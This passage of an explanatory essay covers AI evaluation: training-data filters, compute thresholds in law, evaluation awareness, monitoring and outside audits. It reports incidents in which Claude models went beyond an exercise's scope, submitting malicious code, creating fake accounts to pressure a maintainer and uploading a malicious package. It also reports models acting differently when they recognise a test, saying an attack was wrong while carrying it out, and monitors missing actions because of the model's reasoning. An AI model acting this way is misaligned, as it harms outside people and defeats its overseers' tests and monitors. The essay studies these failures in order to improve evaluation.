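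The *International AI Safety Report* says filters seem to work better for removing broad fields of knowledge than for preventing narrow behaviors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how well filters can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. It also lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Filtering can give good evidence that a model knows little virology, but nobody has a comparable list of documents to delete to prevent dishonesty.

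### Compute thresholds and data summaries

Regulators also use a much cruder input, the total number of calculations used in training. For language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶, and California reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

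These thresholds determine which models get closer scrutiny. They work reasonably well for this because developers can estimate the figure before training, and more computing power generally produces a more capable model. But being below a threshold doesn't mean a model has passed any test. O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models each took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations to train, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold, yet the unfiltered model had learned far more about biological threats. By the same formula, Maiwald's largest protein model took about 6 × 10²¹, and specialized biological models like it could help someone design a dangerous virus.

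The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and details of any synthetic data, including the models that generated it. The details about synthetic data look more useful after the experiments on subliminal learning than they may have to the template's drafters. A California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a similar high-level summary since January 2026. That summary covers the sources of the data, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

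The EU summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and a list of domains is too coarse to predict what a model knows. Summaries for O'Brien's two models could have listed nearly the same sources. Neither law requires the developer to prove that the summary matches the data it used. Choi and colleagues' transcript would let an auditor check whether it does.

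## What does an outcome test show about a model that can recognise tests?

An outcome test measures how a model behaves on the test cases. If the model can recognise that they are tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, it may behave differently in real use. Whether a case is a test is a hidden attribute, like an applicant's sex in a loan file without a sex column. The model isn't told, but it may infer this from clues the tester failed to remove, such as a fictional company, a task with no solution or a user whose messages read as if a machine wrote them.

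Removing these clues is about as hard as removing proxies for race. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

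### How far can results in testing and in use differ?

The limit that Feldman and colleagues' certificate places on the gap between two groups also applies when the groups are test inputs and real inputs:

|failure rate in testing − failure rate in use| ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest achievable BER)

A predictor now tries to tell test inputs from real ones, and the BER is the average of its error rates on the two. If the lowest achievable BER is 0.45, the model's failure rates on test and real inputs can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If it is 0.02, they can differ by up to 96 points, and the limit is almost useless.

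Even a tight limit on the difference between the failure rates in testing and in use is too loose for rare harms. In the earlier example, 300 trials without a failure put the rate in testing below about 1 percent. If the lowest achievable BER is 0.45, the rate in use could still be 11 percent. To guarantee that the two rates differ by no more than one in a million, that BER would have to be at least 0.4999995, which no realistic sample could confirm. A tester's own detector may also fail to separate test inputs from real ones even though the model can.

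A model that recognizes tests can behave differently in them, but recognition alone doesn't show that it does. Suppose two models recognize every test. The first causes harm in 3 percent of cases, both in tests and in real use. The second causes harm in 3 percent of real cases but never in tests. The test result is accurate for the first model and misleading for the second. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the clues that a case is a test, keep the task the same, and see whether the behavior changes.

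The two failure rates can also differ when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Testers often choose difficult or unusual situations, so the model may fail more often in testing than in use.

### How well do models recognize tests?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a BER of about 0.25 and a possible gap of 50 points. The human AUC corresponds to a possible gap of about 68 points, which is more relevant to a future model that could match people.

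*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models distinguish evaluations from real use well above chance. Open-source models acting as judges had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.81, which correspond to possible gaps of roughly 41 to 47 points.

Developers have started to report whether recognising a test affects what a model does. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activations during simulated audits. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

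The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behavior. This is a serious omission because the 43 percent would include cases with opposite effects. A model that declines to attack a computer because it recognizes a test of its conduct would look safer than it is, while one that attacks because it concludes that nothing in the exercise is real could look more dangerous.

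### Why did newer models attack less?

AISI ran into this problem when it investigated an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving a secret from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

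In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with simulated responses in place of the internet. They started just before the model submitted the code, and they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In separate runs, they asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue.

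When asked what it should do, Mythos 5 usually answered, after about four additions, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. That answer would have reassured a tester who only asked the question. But when the model continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. It also attacked in 3 of 25 runs in which the summary contained a section with instructions not to.

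The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises to see whether the models would try to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the task.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
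| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles might go ahead where there are fewer.

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. They also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions and limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, although 45 percent of its answers identified such a test when the researchers asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently credit the lower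 attack rates to better alignment.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose an old model and a new one both attack in 60 percent of runs when they don't recognize a test, and never when they do. The old model recognizes 10 percent of tests and the new one 90 percent. The measured attack rate falls from 54 to 6 percent, although the new model is just as likely to attack in real use.

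However, recognition alone would have to be nearly perfect to explain the actual figures. If Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5, and recognition always prevented an attack, Mythos 5.1 would need to recognize the test in at least 99.5 percent of runs to bring the attack rate down to 0.3 percent. Recognition that frequent can't be ruled out, because models may recognize tests without mentioning it, but the need for such a high rate makes some real improvement more likely.

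Other evidence of improvement comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic replayed the moment in an earlier incident when Mythos 5 committed itself to uploading malicious software to the real internet. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Mythos 5 in about 23 percent. Because the record came from a real system, it should have contained fewer signs of simulation than an invented exercise. But each replay lasted one turn, and in replays of another incident Opus 5 almost always proceeded.

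Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same intermediate checkpoint, one of them with more exercises that reward respecting boundaries. That version scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the released version scored 4.1. This supports the explanation that alignment training helped, although these scores also came from simulated tests.

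### Mistaking the real world for a test

The September assessment covers four incidents involving the opposite error. In each, Anthropic told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

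To test whether the evidence was ambiguous, the researchers showed each response from the outside systems to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1 percent.

Training may contribute to this bias, because many training environments are simulations. If 99 percent of the environments a model encounters were simulated, evidence ten times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one would raise the chance that the environment is real from 1 percent to only about 9 percent. But the separate copies had the same training and usually recognized the evidence, so most of the difference must come from the context that built up during the task.

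Clearer evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs of a real system increased how often it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real, from about 11 percent of replays to about 88 percent. It continued to act outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without those signs. An explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

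In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 did not make this mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Signs that the target was real made no difference to its behavior, but a notice prohibiting access cut the rate at which it acted against the target from about 69 to 23 percent. A test of this model that varied only how real the surroundings seemed would have missed the effect of the notice.

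These incidents make it risky to dismiss harmful behavior in a test because the model reasoned that the situation was fake. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. In all of these runs, the model reasoned as if its surroundings or the people in them were fake. Even if the models misbehaved only because they correctly recognized a simulation, a model that also mistakes real systems for simulations may behave just as badly in use, and a bad test result would then be an accurate warning.

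The exact rates should still be read with caution, since the software that ran the exercise was trying to provoke harmful behavior. The results for GPT-6 Astra are even harder to interpret, because in 89 percent of AISI's simulated runs the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat undesired behavior as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

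### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make test inputs harder to distinguish from real ones, which reduces how far the failure rates can differ. A tester can check her progress by training a detector to tell the two kinds apart. If the detector succeeds, she knows that the test is unrealistic and can see from the features it relies on what to fix, so she learns more than she would if it failed.

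Tests are easiest to make realistic when the tester can reuse records of real conversations. This is harder for an agent that works for hours, because the tester has to simulate the response to every action. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because the model noticed the simulation so often. Connecting the agent to real systems solves that problem, but it can turn a test into an attack on strangers, as happened in July. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

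A realistic test also has to include the situation in which the problem occurs. Anthropic says that before these incidents it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the problem was, and it has since added exercises of this kind.

### Monitoring in actual use

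Monitoring a model in use avoids the need to generalise from test cases to real ones, because the cases are real. But the auditor finds a failure only once it has begun, and she needs a reliable way to spot it among a very large number of records. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of records.

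A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the model's records from the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and responses, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

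Leaving out the reasoning isn't a general solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor flagged the model only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor did not flag the actions alone. An auditor would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen can also prevent harm. Anthropic reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch behavior like this, but it built them after the incidents, so it is still uncertain how well they handle unfamiliar failures.

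### Examining internal representations

An auditor who can read a model's activations can look for signs that it has recognized a test, even if the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic's 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 came from such readings. They carry the same uncertainty as probes for race in a hiring model, because information inside the model may not affect its decisions. The tools can also be wrong. One tool used in the September assessment describes the model's activations in ordinary language, and Anthropic warns that it sometimes makes things up. The company says only that the readings "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state.

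Editing the representation would be more informative than reading it. Karvonen and Marks reduced racial gaps in hiring decisions by moving the model's representation of every candidate to the midpoint of a direction associated with race. An auditor could do the same for a direction that separates tests from real use, then run the test again. If the failure rate rises after this edit but not after random edits of the same size, recognition was probably suppressing failures. As with race, an unchanged rate would be weaker evidence that recognition had no effect. Anthropic's reports lack this kind of measurement, according to cheema.

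An outsider can't run this experiment on a commercial model by prompting it. AISI had the models' full written reasoning, which outsiders usually don't get, but it lacked details of how the companies had trained the models. It therefore could not establish why Mythos 5 gave one answer when questioned and acted differently during the task.

### Closer access for outside assessors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the company's own alignment assessment. It also lists a limitation: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If so, an important part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, and readers outside the company have little way to find out.

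METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve.

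The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not run experiments. The internal version still helped, because it included examples missing from the public one that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

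Newer agreements give assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), published after METR had taken on the review, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

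Access like this could address several of the obstacles above. An embedded assessor might compare test records with records of real use, find out which training exercises changed between two models, or ask for an experiment on a model's internals. But none of these agreements guarantees that she will see everything she needs, and she may be unable to show anyone else what she sees.

METR's first work under high access, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, shows the trade-off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about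 risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.
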